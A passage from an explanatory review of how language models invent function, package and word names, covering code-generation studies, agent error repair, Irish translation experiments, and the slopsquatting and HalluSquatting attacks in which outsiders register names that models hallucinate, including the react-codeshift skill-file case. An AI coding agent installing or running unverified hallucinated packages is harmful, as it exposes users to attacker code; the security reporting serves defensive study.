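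The damage therefore comes from poor search. For the small model StarCoder2 3B, documentation stopped hurting results on common functions once the search was right more than 80% of the time. When the search was always right, the model's share of valid calls over all tasks rose from 41.80% to 87.14%. Most of that gain came from the list of parameters, since the share was only 52.73% when the prompt gave just the correct function name.

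For the last row of the table, the researchers supplied documentation only if the first attempt named a function that wasn't in their index, or if the model had given any token of the name a probability below 0.8. GPT-4o then received documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. This works because calls were more likely to be invalid when the model gave the function's name a lower probability.

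### Private code

A company's own code is an extreme case of rare code, since a model trained on public text has normally never seen it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, took 200 pieces of code from an internal project at the Chinese technology company Huawei. Half needed a call to a public library, and half needed a call to the project's own code. They tested four small models from 2023: CodeLlama with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and DeepSeek Coder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion.

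On average, the models hallucinated 12.75% of the calls to public libraries and 85.25% of the calls to Huawei's own code. Larger models did only slightly better. In a later test on 109 other pieces of internal code, Huawei's PanguCoder had a hallucination rate of 85.45% with 11 billion parameters and 84.54% with 34 billion. A larger model may learn more from a few examples, but these models had none for this code.

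These percentages probably overstate how often the models invented a name, because Chen and colleagues also count the misuse of a real function as a hallucination. In their main experiment, the share of hallucinated calls and the share of calls with the expected name add up to 100–104% for every model and method. Nearly any call other than the expected one therefore seems to have counted as hallucinated, even if the function existed.

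One of their examples shows why private names are hard to guess. A Java class called `Reaction` sets a value with `setReact` and reads it with `willReact`. CodeLlama 7B wrote `isReacting` instead. When the researchers added similar code from the project to the prompt, the model wrote `getReact`, the name many Java programmers would expect alongside `setReact`. As with the missing `to_sas` in pandas, the invented name fits a sensible pattern that the library doesn't follow.

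Chen and colleagues also put valid function names in the prompt, and the models still failed on 44% of the calls to Huawei's code. StarCoder2 3B did much better in CloudAPIBench when it received documentation for exactly the function it needed, but a model that gets several valid names still has to choose among them.

Eghbali and Pradel (2024), in *De-Hallucinator*, found the same problem on a smaller scale. They asked CodeGen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, to complete 50 functions from ten public Python projects. It got 13 right, and in 22 of the other 37 it missed at least one call that the correct code contained. Not all of these were inventions, since a model can also leave out a call or rewrite code that already exists. Eghbali and Pradel also examined machine-written tests for 12 JavaScript projects. On average, 16.4% of the tests failed with an error message typical of a nonexistent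 function.

None of these models could search the project's files for the right name, as coding agents now do. But context from the project doesn't always remove the errors. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which models write tests for existing code in several programming languages, it changed the type of error more than it reduced errors overall. In Go, models went from inventing packages to inventing functions inside real ones. Go programs have to list their imports explicitly, which helps models get package names right but not the names of the functions inside.

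### Old versions and similar libraries

Cipollone and colleagues found that models rarely call functions that have since disappeared from a library, even though training text mixes all of its versions together. In the code task, functions from the wrong version made up at most 1.2% of the answers from every OpenAI, Google and Anthropic model. In uncertain cases, the models tended to use common functions that exist in most versions.

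Parameters from the wrong version are more common. They made up 4.0% to 6.3% of the parameters in GPT-5.5's full lists, depending on the library, and up to about 14% for older models. Including the version number in the prompt didn't improve any model family's choice of function. A model may have learned both the old and the new form without learning which version each belongs to. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores overall, but models still did worse on functions that had changed, especially in recent versions.

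Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested what models do when told about a library change they can't have learned in training. They collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries and gave 11 older models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, a short description of each change. The models tried to use the new version in 74.64% of cases, and 42.55% of those attempts ran. With the full documentation, 66.36% ran. When a model didn't adopt the change, it most often left out the new function, but sometimes it used the old one or invented one. Asking the models to check their code against the documentation also helped.

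Models can also carry names over from a similar library, as when they confuse pandas and Polars. *AI-Generated Code Issues* suggests the same cause for some of the wrong parameters that developers reported. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria and Pârțachi, 2026) describes a related problem in moving Android apps from an old API to a new one. Models can identify which new function should replace the old one, but they invent some of the code needed to call it, such as imports and constants.

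Models also invent theorem names when writing mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, and its library Mathlib contains many theorems that a proof can use by name. *Construction-Verification* (2026) describes a model that tried to use a theorem called `convexHull_eq_sInter`, which does not exist. Mathlib does have `convexHull_eq_iInter`, which states what the model needed. In Mathlib's naming system, `sInter` and `iInter` are two ways of writing an intersection of sets, and the model picked the wrong one.

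*Construction-Verification* takes the error as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of reasoning within the formal system. That seems too harsh here, because the mathematical idea was right and only one letter of the name was wrong. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems in Lean, treats wrong guesses at the names of real theorems as a separate type of error.

### One wrong call leads to another

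A model predicts each token from the text so far, so an invented name influences everything that follows. Jain and colleagues point out that after an invented call, a model may also invent the code that handles the call's result. The programmer then has to correct both.

Dasu and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate in their study, how to clean up HTML from users with the npm package `@secure-io/sanitize`, which does not exist. The model attributed the package to Microsoft, gave an install command and described its options. These details are consistent with each other, which makes the answer more convincing, and the mention of Microsoft gives a reader less reason to check.

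Neither Jain and colleagues nor Dasu and colleagues measured how many errors start this way. But a count of invented functions can overstate the number of separate mistakes, because one false name can lead a model to invent a list of functions and options.

### Running the code and reading the error

The models in the studies so far mostly wrote their code without running it. A coding agent can run the program, read the error message and try again. An invented function should be among the easiest errors to fix this way, because Python's AttributeError message includes the missing function's name and the agent can search the library for the right one.

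Agents also make invalid calls to their own tools, such as the commands they use to edit files. *StateMirror* (2026) analyses 4,398 agent sessions and presents a program that checks each tool call before it runs. With feedback from the program, agents corrected 95% of the invalid calls, and their tasks took 15.8% less time. The result suggests agents can usually fix a bad call when they get a clear, early message about it, though these were not calls to libraries.

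Repairs in code can also be small. *Trellis* (2026) looks at errors reported by a compiler, a program that translates code and checks it before it runs. In 40–60% of successful repairs, changing the lines the agent had just edited was enough to fix the error. Finding the repair can still take a lot of tokens and time.

Looking a name up first takes less work. The agent prompt in *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematical statements into Lean, lists three mistakes as the cause of most failures. The first is inventing theorem names, and the agent is instructed to search Mathlib and "not guess and hope". The prompt gives no measurements, but it suggests that invented names remained a practical problem even for an agent with a compiler and several search tools.

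Running code does not always lead to a fix. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of agents that fix bugs, reports that when commercial agents were free to run code, they changed it afterwards in only 49.2% of cases, and the errors they found often did not lead to a correct fix. Many of those bugs are probably harder to repair than a wrong name.

Python raises an AttributeError only when it reaches the line that calls the invented function, so the function stays in the program if no test reaches that line. A real function that is wrong for the task may never raise an error. Cipollone and colleagues make this point about agents, which look up documentation only when they notice that something is missing. An agent that runs its code should therefore remove most invented functions from the parts it tests, but many wrong real functions will remain.

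### Programming languages with little training data

If models make more errors with rare functions, they should also make more in rare programming languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on the same problems in nine languages. On average, the models solved 79% of the problems in Python and Java and 62% in five less common languages, such as Lua and Racket. They solved 9% in Gleam and MoonBit, two languages so new that the models had seen almost no code in them. On the hardest set of problems, no model solved more than about 1% in either language.

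Syntax errors made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit, and up to 90% of o3-mini's. A program with a syntax error fails whether or not its functions exist. The study did not count invented functions separately, so it's unclear whether models invent more of them in rare languages.

Factors other than the amount of text also matter. All four models did better in Lua than in R on most of the problems, although GitHub has nearly twice as many R projects. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua is easier because it resembles Python. Habits from a familiar language thus seem to help where the other language works the same way, although habits from pandas cause errors where Polars differs.

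More recent models have the same difficulty when they can't work as agents. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on deliberately strange programming languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of them with the language's documentation in the prompt, and 6.2% when it could also see the results of running its code and revise it up to five times.

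GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of the same Brainfuck problems when it worked as an agent. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let it save files, run code without limit and submit up to three answers per problem. It averaged 99.7% across four unfamiliar languages. The agent often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, so it could work mostly in a language it had learned well. When the researchers banned this method, it solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems (36%).

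Weaker agents gained much less from the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% over the four languages, and letting it run code more often hardly helped in the two languages tested, one of which was Brainfuck. Written advice based on the best agents' methods also made little difference to weaker agents. With a set of ready-made Python helper functions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems instead of 12, but Haiku solved only 7 instead of 4.

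Brainfuck has no library of functions to remember, so these results concern unfamiliar syntax and logic more than invented names. An agent working with an obscure library must also find out what the library's functions are called, which it can usually do by searching the code.

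## Invented names that someone then makes real

An install command that contains an invented package name fails, and the programmer or agent who ran it sees an error. If somebody then registers the name, the same command downloads whatever they have published under it, and no error appears.

Only a library's own developers can add an invented function such as `write_csv` to it, so the main danger is from names that anyone can register, such as package names. Invented functions and features have turned out better, because some developers have built what the models kept suggesting.

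### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that language models invent, so that people or agents who trust the models install it. The word combines "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made content, with typosquatting, an older attack in which someone registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for typing errors. Gooding (2025), in *The Rise of Slopsquatting*, credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation and its spread to the developer Andrew Nesbitt. Nesbitt called it the "AI brother of typosquatting" in a short definition reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

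Invented package names are easy to register because anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload, as Churilov points out. Gooding writes that many people now describe a program and let a model write all of it, which makes them less likely to look at a package's name before installing the package.

Bar Lanyado, the security researcher who measured early invention rates in 2023, also tested whether anyone would install an invented package. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, Lanyado uploaded an empty package under a name that models had invented, and it had over 30,000 downloads in three months. The name was also the command for a real tool, whose package has a different name. The README file of an Alibaba research project also used the command's name for the package. Some of the downloads may therefore have come from people who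 followed a wrong instruction or guessed the package name from the command, without using a model.

Spracklen and colleagues decided not to register any of the invented names they collected. Gooding explains that even empty packages could have misled people or disrupted the registries.

### `react-codeshift`

The best-documented case comes from Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) describes a search for instructions that mention packages nobody has published. Many such instructions use `npx`, a command that runs an npm package and downloads it first if necessary. Eriksen found one unpublished name, `react-codeshift`, in more than 200 repositories (project folders) on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code.

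The name `react-codeshift` merges two real ones. `jscodeshift`, from Facebook, is a tool for running scripts that rewrite code. `react-codemod` is a collection of such scripts for React, a library for building web pages. A programmer who knew both could easily believe that `react-codeshift` existed too.

Eriksen traced the name to a single change on October 17, 2025, when someone added 47 machine-written "skills" to a public collection. A skill is a text file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of the 47 included an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`, followed by file paths that looked like those of the real tools. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed the skills.

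After that, the name spread by copying. By January 14, 2026, it was in 237 repositories, none of them well known. About 100 were direct copies of the original collection, and one user had put the file into more than 30 projects. Someone had translated the file into Japanese and left the command unchanged. All 237 repositories trace back to the same source, so a single invention by a model may account for all of them. Studies that count how often models invent names would not measure this kind of spread.

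No harm followed because Eriksen registered the name on January 14 and published an empty package under it. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new npm package because security scanners and sites that keep copies of npm download everything. Downloads of an unused package then usually drop to zero, but `react-codeshift` had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days.

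Eriksen attributes these twelve downloads to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, although a download by an agent is counted the same way as one by a person who ran the same command. Twelve is also a small number for a name that appears in 237 repositories. But if an attacker had registered the name first, each of the twelve downloads could have run malicious code. `npx` asks for confirmation before it installs a missing package, but Eriksen expects agents and most people to confirm without checking.

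The name now exists on npm, so a simple lookup in the registry would no longer flag it as invented.

### Repositories, skills and web addresses

Agents also fetch repositories and skills by name, and they can get those names wrong far more often than package names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models gave invented names in up to 85% of requests to copy a repository and up to 100% of requests to install a skill. The same names recurred across different models and wordings of the request. The researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit, showed that an attack that exploits these names, which they call HalluSquatting, could make several widely used AI tools run an outsider's code.

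SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* lists Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI among the tools at risk. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing and held back details that attackers could reuse.

The two percentages are the highest the researchers found, not averages. They come from requests for popular resources, which are often too new to be in a model's training data, so they may not hold for older projects. Models made far fewer of these mistakes when they searched for the resource first. Because the researchers put only harmless content online, their tests don't show how often GitHub or a skill marketplace would have caught a malicious version. The researchers did not build the "botnets" of the title, which are networks of hijacked computers, but they argue that an attacker could.

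Web addresses have the same weakness, because anyone can buy an unused one. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that models consistently invent addresses for real brands. It monitored the addresses it considered most important and saw attackers register some 18 to 51 days after it had predicted their use. In one case, the attacker used an AI coding assistant to build a fake site to steal people's details.

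This is better evidence of a real threat than a laboratory test, but it doesn't prove that the attackers got the addresses from a model. Criminals were registering plausible addresses for well-known brands long before language models existed, so a model and a criminal may have guessed the same address independently.

### How often people register invented package names

Churilov has the only figures on how often people register package names that models invented. On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent the list of names that all five tested models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that scans packages for malware. The next day, Churilov published the same list by mistake, and it stayed online until November 7. Nearly all the other invented names in the study had never been public, so Churilov could compare the two groups to check whether publication led people to register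 more names.

Churilov wrote down the groups and the main test before looking anything up. Of the 2,282 invented names, people had registered 25 within about six months: 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%). Half of those 24 were registered within 89 days.

Names that all five models invent may attract more registrations even without publication. The main test therefore compared the published names with unpublished names that exactly four models had invented, matched by length and by how often the models wrote them. People had registered 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5.

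Churilov found no detectable effect, but the test was weak because groups this small could reliably reveal only a jump from about 1% to about 10.5%. Few people may have seen the list, since the archive that contained it had only 20 downloads. Many of the published names were also impossible to register. PyPI blocks some names and treats certain spellings as identical, and some npm names belong to an organisation's reserved space. When PyPI and Socket reviewed the original list, they found that an outsider could register 53 of the names, fewer than half. A public list containing only available names might attract far more interest.

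Only one of the 25 registrations was certainly malicious. Someone registered an npm name after the models had suggested it and published malware there, which npm removed. Another was an empty package whose publisher said it was reserving the name. The only published name that anyone registered also held an empty package. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect, so they could be attacks, defensive registrations by researchers or ordinary software.

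Models invent names that sound sensible, so a developer naming a new package may well choose the same one by coincidence. Testing whether models' suggestions lead people to register names would require a comparison list of equally plausible names that no model had suggested. Churilov's study has no such list, so the 1.1% could be mostly coincidence. That figure also covers only six months, and attackers have longer than that to register names that models keep suggesting.

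Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had previously hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. These are separate from the 2,282, since someone had already registered them. They show that models sometimes recommend names that attackers have used, but not that the attackers got the names from models. A typosquatter and a model may both come up with the same slight variation on a real package's name, and the models may even have seen some of the names in their training data.

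These 23 names are probably less dangerous now than they sound. npm has taken over the 13 names on its registry and replaced them with harmless placeholders. Socket judged that one such placeholder on the original list could not be exploited. It's unclear whether anyone could register the ten PyPI names again.

Some of the 23 names linked to malware may have hosted a researcher's test. Churilov relied on OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. According to OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks such packages, 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV between October 2024 and January 2025 came from bug bounty researchers, who look for security flaws in return for rewards.

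These figures suggest that slopsquatting happens but was still rare in 2026, at least for the names in this study. They don't measure how much damage it does, because nobody counted how many people installed the malicious package. One malicious registration could matter more than hundreds of harmless ones if its name is among the few that models suggest repeatedly.

### Attacks with an uncertain link to models

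Larger attacks have also been called slopsquatting, usually on weak evidence. Koi Security (2025) described a campaign it named PhantomRaven, which used 126 malicious npm packages to steal passwords and access keys from developers. The packages had more than 86,000 installs. Koi says the attacker chose names that models invent, but its examples are shortened forms of real package names, which a person could easily invent too.

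Koi did not report testing whether any model would recommend the names. It says that some victims installed the packages on an AI's advice, but it doesn't explain how it knows. Many of the other names on its list look like the internal packages of particular companies. Attackers were registering such names years before coding assistants became common, hoping that a company's computers would download the public package instead of the private one.

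A campaign in August 2026 has an even weaker connection. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* uses the term in its headline but says the names may be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes the names in the same attack as combinations of a few recurring terms with other words. An attacker can generate such names with a short script, and they need not match anything a model would suggest.

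Much of this reporting comes from companies that sell protection against malicious packages, which gives them a reason to present the threat as new. The packages were real and harmful, but it remains unproven that language models sent people to them. A researcher could easily test this by giving models ordinary programming tasks and counting how often the attackers' package names appear.

### Building what the model expected

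When a language model invents a product feature, the product's developers can respond by building it. Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) reports that the site's error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations, which people were uploading instead of sheet music. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a simple way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters.

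Soundslice had never supported tablature in this form. Adrian Holovaty, who helps run the site, was puzzled for weeks and eventually tried ChatGPT, which gave instructions to open a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it. PC Gamer quotes Holovaty as saying that 5 to 10 such images arrived each day for a month or two, which comes to about 150 to 600 in all.

The company considered posting a notice telling users to ignore ChatGPT. Instead, it built the importer and changed the text on its site to mention the feature. Holovaty was glad to offer a useful tool but felt forced into it, and asked, "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?"

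ChatGPT was wrong about Soundslice, but the people who followed its instructions did want to hear their tablature, and a music site was a reasonable place to try. Without the false claim, Holovaty might never have learned about them. However, the importer had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year, so building it took time from work the company had thought more important.

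Adding a function can take much less work. In *Gaslight-driven development*, Niki gives an example from Instant, a database for app developers. Instant had one function, `tx.update`, for both adding new records and changing existing ones. Models kept writing `tx.create` to add a record, so Instant's developers added `tx.create`. The database could already add records, so only the name was missing. A `to_sas` function for pandas, by contrast, would need new code for saving files in the SAS format.

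Niki argues that this can improve an API. Models have learned from a huge number of other libraries, so they tend to guess the most obvious name, which is probably what a new user would guess too. A person who guesses wrong usually checks the documentation and corrects the code without telling the developers, whereas developers can easily observe a model's wrong guesses and collect as many as they like. Niki admits that the method fails for a really new design, because the model will keep suggesting the conventional one.

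Some developers now ask for the guesses deliberately. In a Hacker News thread on *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, kragen recommends letting GPT-4 guess how an API works instead of explaining the API to it. If the guess is better than the existing design, kragen changes the API so that the model's code runs. This is easiest for private code with few users. But a model may guess several names for one function, as CodeLlama did for Huawei's `Reaction` class, and developers then have to choose one.

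They can also accept all of them. Steve Yegge has done this with Beads, a program that coding agents use to track their tasks. Yegge says he watched what agents tried to do with Beads and then added it, "until nearly every guess by an agent is now correct" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This took four months and left Beads with more than 100 subcommands, many with several alternative spellings. Yegge gives no figures for how often the agents guess right.

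Yegge says this interface is meant for agents, not people. So many spellings would cause more trouble in a library that people also read and maintain, because its developers would have to document and test each one, and two programmers could write the same operation in ways that look unrelated. Once developers have added a function, it is as real as any other, much as a coined word becomes an ordinary one when enough speakers use it. But a program that calls `tx.create` will still fail on a computer whose copy of Instant predates the function.

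## Invented Irish words in translations

The closest human-language counterpart to the package studies is a small experiment with Irish. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had two ChatGPT models translate three technical texts from English into Irish and found 73 words in the translations that don't exist in the language. About half follow the rules of Irish word formation, so a reader could easily mistake them for real words.

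Irish is a Celtic language with far less text online than English. Devine, Lamb and colleagues (2026) note in *GaelEval*, a set of tests for Scottish Gaelic, that none of the 59 languages OpenAI lists as supported by ChatGPT is Celtic. ChatGPT still writes Irish when asked.

### How Irish builds words

Irish words change at the beginning as well as the end. Many initial consonants soften in certain positions, a change called lenition, which Irish spelling shows with an added h. For example, *cumhacht* ("power") becomes *chumhacht*. Among other things, lenition marks the past tense of verbs. It also usually occurs after a prefix and often affects the second part of a compound word. It never affects the letters l and r.

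Irish word endings show tense, person and number. Vowels are either broad (a, o and u) or slender (e and i), and an ending has to match the last vowel of the stem. One present-tense ending is therefore -ann after a broad vowel and -eann after a slender one. Plurals are harder to predict. Nouns fall into five classes, and *bróg* ("shoe") becomes *bróga* while *dip* ("dip") becomes *dipeanna*.

### Three texts and two models

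In a pilot test, Castilho and colleagues found invented words in translations of scientific and medical texts, but none in translations of general news. So for the main test they chose material likely to produce more of them: an article about wind turbines, another about Arm computer processors, and a TED talk about creating synthetic life.

The researchers prompted the model to "translate all words except named entities" and to add no comments. If the model left a word in English, they pointed it out and told the model to translate the whole text again, including that word.

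The researchers tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. At the time, ChatGPT switched users to the smaller model after 50 messages in three hours, so they could get Irish text from it without having chosen it. The researchers had also tried Copilot and Gemini, but dropped them because they added comments and often refused to translate.

Castilho and colleagues counted the invented nouns and verbs and judged whether each one followed the rules of Irish. They also noticed invented adverbs and a few invented adjectives, but did not count them.

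| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented verbs | 6 | 4 |
| Invented nouns | 15 | 48 |
| Total | 21 | 52 |
| Followed Irish rules | 15 | 21 |
| Broke Irish rules | 6 | 31 |

By the study's count, the three English texts have 4,898, 5,691 and 13,605 tokens, or 24,194 in total. GPT-4o's 21 invented words therefore come to 0.87 per 1,000 tokens (21 ÷ 24,194 × 1,000), and the smaller model's 52 come to 2.15. The paper gives 0.86 and 2.14, apparently because the researchers cut off the extra digits instead of rounding.

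These rates are probably much too low, because the Irish study seems to have counted characters as tokens. It gives 13,605 tokens for the TED talk, which has 130 sentences, or about 105 tokens per sentence. *DELA Corpus* (Castilho, Cavalheiro Camargo and colleagues, 2021), which describes the collection the texts come from, lists only 2,485 tokens for what seems to be the same talk. All 15 news texts in that collection total 10,871 tokens, but the Irish study reports 10,589 for just two of them.

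The larger figure for the talk is 5.5 times the smaller one. An English word plus a space is about that many characters long, so the larger figure is probably a character count and the smaller one a word count. If the same ratio holds for the other two texts, the three together have about 4,400 words. GPT-4o's rate would then be about 5 invented words per 1,000, and the smaller model's about 12.

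These rates leave out repetition. The smaller model used one invented word, *gaothchumhachta*, nine times, but the study's totals only add up if each spelling is counted once. The totals therefore understate how often a reader of the translations would come across invented words.

Neither version of the rate is comparable with the roughly 5% of package names that recent models invent, because the Irish rates are shares of all the words in a text, including "the" and "of". A fairer comparison would need the share of technical terms that the models invented, but the study didn't count the technical terms.

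### Verbs, compounds and borrowed sounds

Some of the invented verbs are English verbs with Irish endings. GPT-4o translated "tends", which has no single-verb equivalent in Irish, as *tendeann*. The ending -eann correctly matches the slender e of "tend". The smaller model translated "simulate" as *simulaíonn*, which also has a correct ending.

Other verbs come from Irish nouns. The TED talk explains that triplets of DNA letters "code for" amino acids, and both models made a verb from *cód*, the Irish noun for "code". The smaller model wrote *códann*, while GPT-4o wrote *códálann*, perhaps by analogy with *tástáil* ("to test"), whose present tense is *tástálann*. The smaller model also translated "you know" as *aknowimid*, which looks like an attempt at "we acknowledge" with an Irish ending, although the Irish alphabet has no k.

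The compounds join real Irish words, much as the package name `react-codeshift` joins parts of two real names. For "windmill", the smaller model wrote *gaothmhoill*, from *gaoth* ("wind") and *moill* ("delay"). It correctly added lenition to the second part, but it seems to have used *moill* only because it looks like "mill". For "wind turbine", it wrote *gaothchumhachta*, from the words for "wind" and "power", where a human translator wrote *tuirbín gaoithe*. GPT-4o translated "benchmarks" as *bhinncheisteanna*, from the words for "peak" and "questions".

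A third group consists of English words respelled phonetically in Irish, although Irish already has its own words for them. Castilho and colleagues call this "Lazy Gaelicisation". The smaller model translated "blades" as *blaide* instead of *lanna*, and GPT-4o translated "triplets" as *tripléid* instead of *tríríní*. Anyone who knows English can probably guess what these words mean. Irish speakers also adapt English words like this, especially in casual speech.

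"Lazy" seems a little unfair, because the correct Irish word is often a borrowing too. "Cassettes" is *caiséid* in Irish, and the smaller model wrote *cásáidí*. "Alchemy" is *ailceimice*, and the model wrote *alcaimíocht*, using a common Irish ending for abstract nouns. The model was right to adapt the foreign word in both cases, but it didn't produce the form that Irish speakers had settled on. Similarly, `write_csv` is wrong in pandas only because the developers chose the name `to_csv`.

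GPT-4o invented three words where Castilho and colleagues found no official Irish term. The first was *fótamhicreagraf* for "photomicrograph", a photograph taken through a microscope. The second was *micririaltóir* for "microcontroller", a small computer on a chip. It is well formed but not quite right, because *rialtóir* means a person who controls something, and a control on a device is a *rialtán*. The third was *Seanríochtaí*, literally "old kingdoms", for the single-celled organisms called Archaea. The smaller model invented no words of this kind.

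The most misleading invention may be *laigeas*, which the smaller model used for "bending moments", a measure of how strongly forces bend a structure. It looks and sounds like an Irish word, but no part of it means anything relevant. An engineer who read that a machine can withstand a certain amount of *laigeas* would have to work out the meaning from the unit.

### How many followed the rules

Fifteen of the 21 words GPT-4o invented (71%) followed Irish rules, compared with 21 of 52 (40%) for the smaller model. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, 96% of GPT-2's new English words were well formed. GPT-2 was far weaker than either model, but it was trained on English text and was writing English.

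The smaller model invented 31 more words than GPT-4o, and 25 of the extra words broke the rules of Irish word formation. The models were much closer on well-formed inventions, with 21 from the smaller model and 15 from GPT-4o. This fits the idea that a model can avoid malformed words by learning how a language builds words, but needs to know the vocabulary to avoid inventing well-formed ones. The pattern would be worrying if it continued in better models, because the remaining inventions would be the ones readers are least likely to notice.

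The percentages are somewhat unreliable because Castilho and colleagues don't report how often different judges agreed, and some of their decisions seem inconsistent. They rejected *simuláid* because its root, "simul", isn't acceptable in Irish, but counted *simulaíonn* and *simulachtóir*, which also contain "simul", as following the rules. They rejected *evólúisian* because the Irish alphabet has no v, but accepted *inventiú* and gave *cileavata* as a correct Irish word.

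At least one of the 73 words may not be an invention. GPT-4o translated "nacelle", the housing at the top of a wind turbine, as *nascáil*, which the researchers translate as "linkage". If *nascáil* is a real word, the model chose the wrong word rather than inventing one, just as a program can call a real function that does the wrong job. Because only 21 words came from GPT-4o, moving two of them from one category to the other would change its percentage by nearly ten points.

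### Pressure from the prompt

The instruction to translate every word probably increased the number of inventions. A human translator who didn't know the Irish for "nacelle" could look it up, describe the thing in other words or leave the term in English. The prompt ruled out leaving it in English, and the follow-up prompt repeated the instruction for any word that hadn't been translated. Spracklen and colleagues put similar pressure on models by requiring package names even for questions that didn't need any.

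The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Irish has ordinary words for "blades" and "designer", and a model that knew them could have followed the instruction without inventing anything. Castilho and colleagues don't report how many of the 73 words appeared only after a follow-up prompt, so it's unclear how much the pressure mattered.

The researchers also chose texts that would produce invented words, because they wanted examples to analyse. Their rates therefore measure how often two models from 2024 invented words in difficult technical material. If the pilot test is a good guide, the rate for translated news stories would be far lower.

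### Everyday sentences and newer models

A later experiment suggests that models also invent Irish words in non-technical texts. In *Grammar Engineering Meets LLMs*, Lam and Uí Dhonnchadha (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, to translate 50 short sentences, such as "The driver starts the tractor", from Cantonese into Irish. Two judges assessed whether each translation was fluent and kept the meaning.

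Only 18% of the translations were fluent when the prompt was in English, and 22% when it was in Cantonese. These figures rose to 36–40% if the judges ignored invented words, so invented words were the only thing wrong with the Irish in about nine of the 50 sentences. More sentences may have contained them, since a sentence with other mistakes would have failed even when invented words were ignored.

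Half of the sentences mention a tractor, which is *tarracóir* in Irish. The model's most common translation was *tráchtóir*, a word that doesn't exist, and it also produced *tróchar*, *trachtar*, *traicéad* and *tráctor*. When translating from Irish, it interpreted *tarracóir* correctly in only 6 of 25 cases. The other interpretations included "thief", "rabbit" and "printer".

The model evidently hadn't learned the word, and it made up Irish-looking words with some of the sounds of "tractor". Models also invent functions most often when their training data contains few examples of the real ones. Which words are rare depends on the language. "Tractor" is an everyday word to an Irish farmer, but *tarracóir* may appear only a few times in the training data of a model trained mostly on English.

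The two Irish experiments differ in too many ways to show whether models are improving. Translating from Cantonese into Irish is probably harder than translating from English, and Cantonese verbs don't show tense, which may explain some of the lost meaning. This model, gpt-oss-120b, is also far from the best available. In *Irish-BLiMP*, McGiff, Tran and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose which of two Irish sentences was correct. Gpt-oss-120b did about as well as chance, while GPT-5 was right 73.5% of the time and native speakers 90.1%.

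Models have improved at Irish since GPT-5. Údarás na Gaeltachta, the development agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking areas, runs a public ranking of models by how well they handle Irish. According to *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), GPT-5 had dropped from second place to sixth by the end of June. Gemini 3 Flash was first, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. But neither the ranking nor *Irish-BLiMP* counts invented words, and a model that is good at choosing between two finished sentences can still make up words when it writes its own.

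The closest test in Welsh used GPT-5. In *Assessing the Impact of CLEAR Prompt Engineering on LLM-based Term Extraction*, Williams and Cooper asked it to list the legal terms in a collection of Welsh exam papers and marking schemes. The terms were already in the text, so the model had much less need to invent any than it would when translating. With loosely worded prompts, it still returned some terms that weren't in the collection and some misspellings, such as *Hunanynysgi* for *hunanysgogi*.

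About 60% of the terms from the loose prompts appeared with a legal label in a Welsh dictionary of educational terms. With detailed prompts, which asked only for terms with established definitions, the share was 69–71%, and almost none of the listed terms were nonexistent. A term that isn't in the dictionary may still be real, so the remaining 30% or so doesn't measure how often terms were invented.

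However, the detailed prompts also produced shorter lists with fewer valid terms. Multiplying the average list length by the share of valid terms gives a drop from about 109 valid terms to 76 with prompts in English, and from about 106 to 97 with prompts in Welsh. Telling a model to give only established terms seems to make it more cautious in general, whereas the Irish prompt had the opposite effect because it demanded a translation for every word.

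### Could the words enter Irish?

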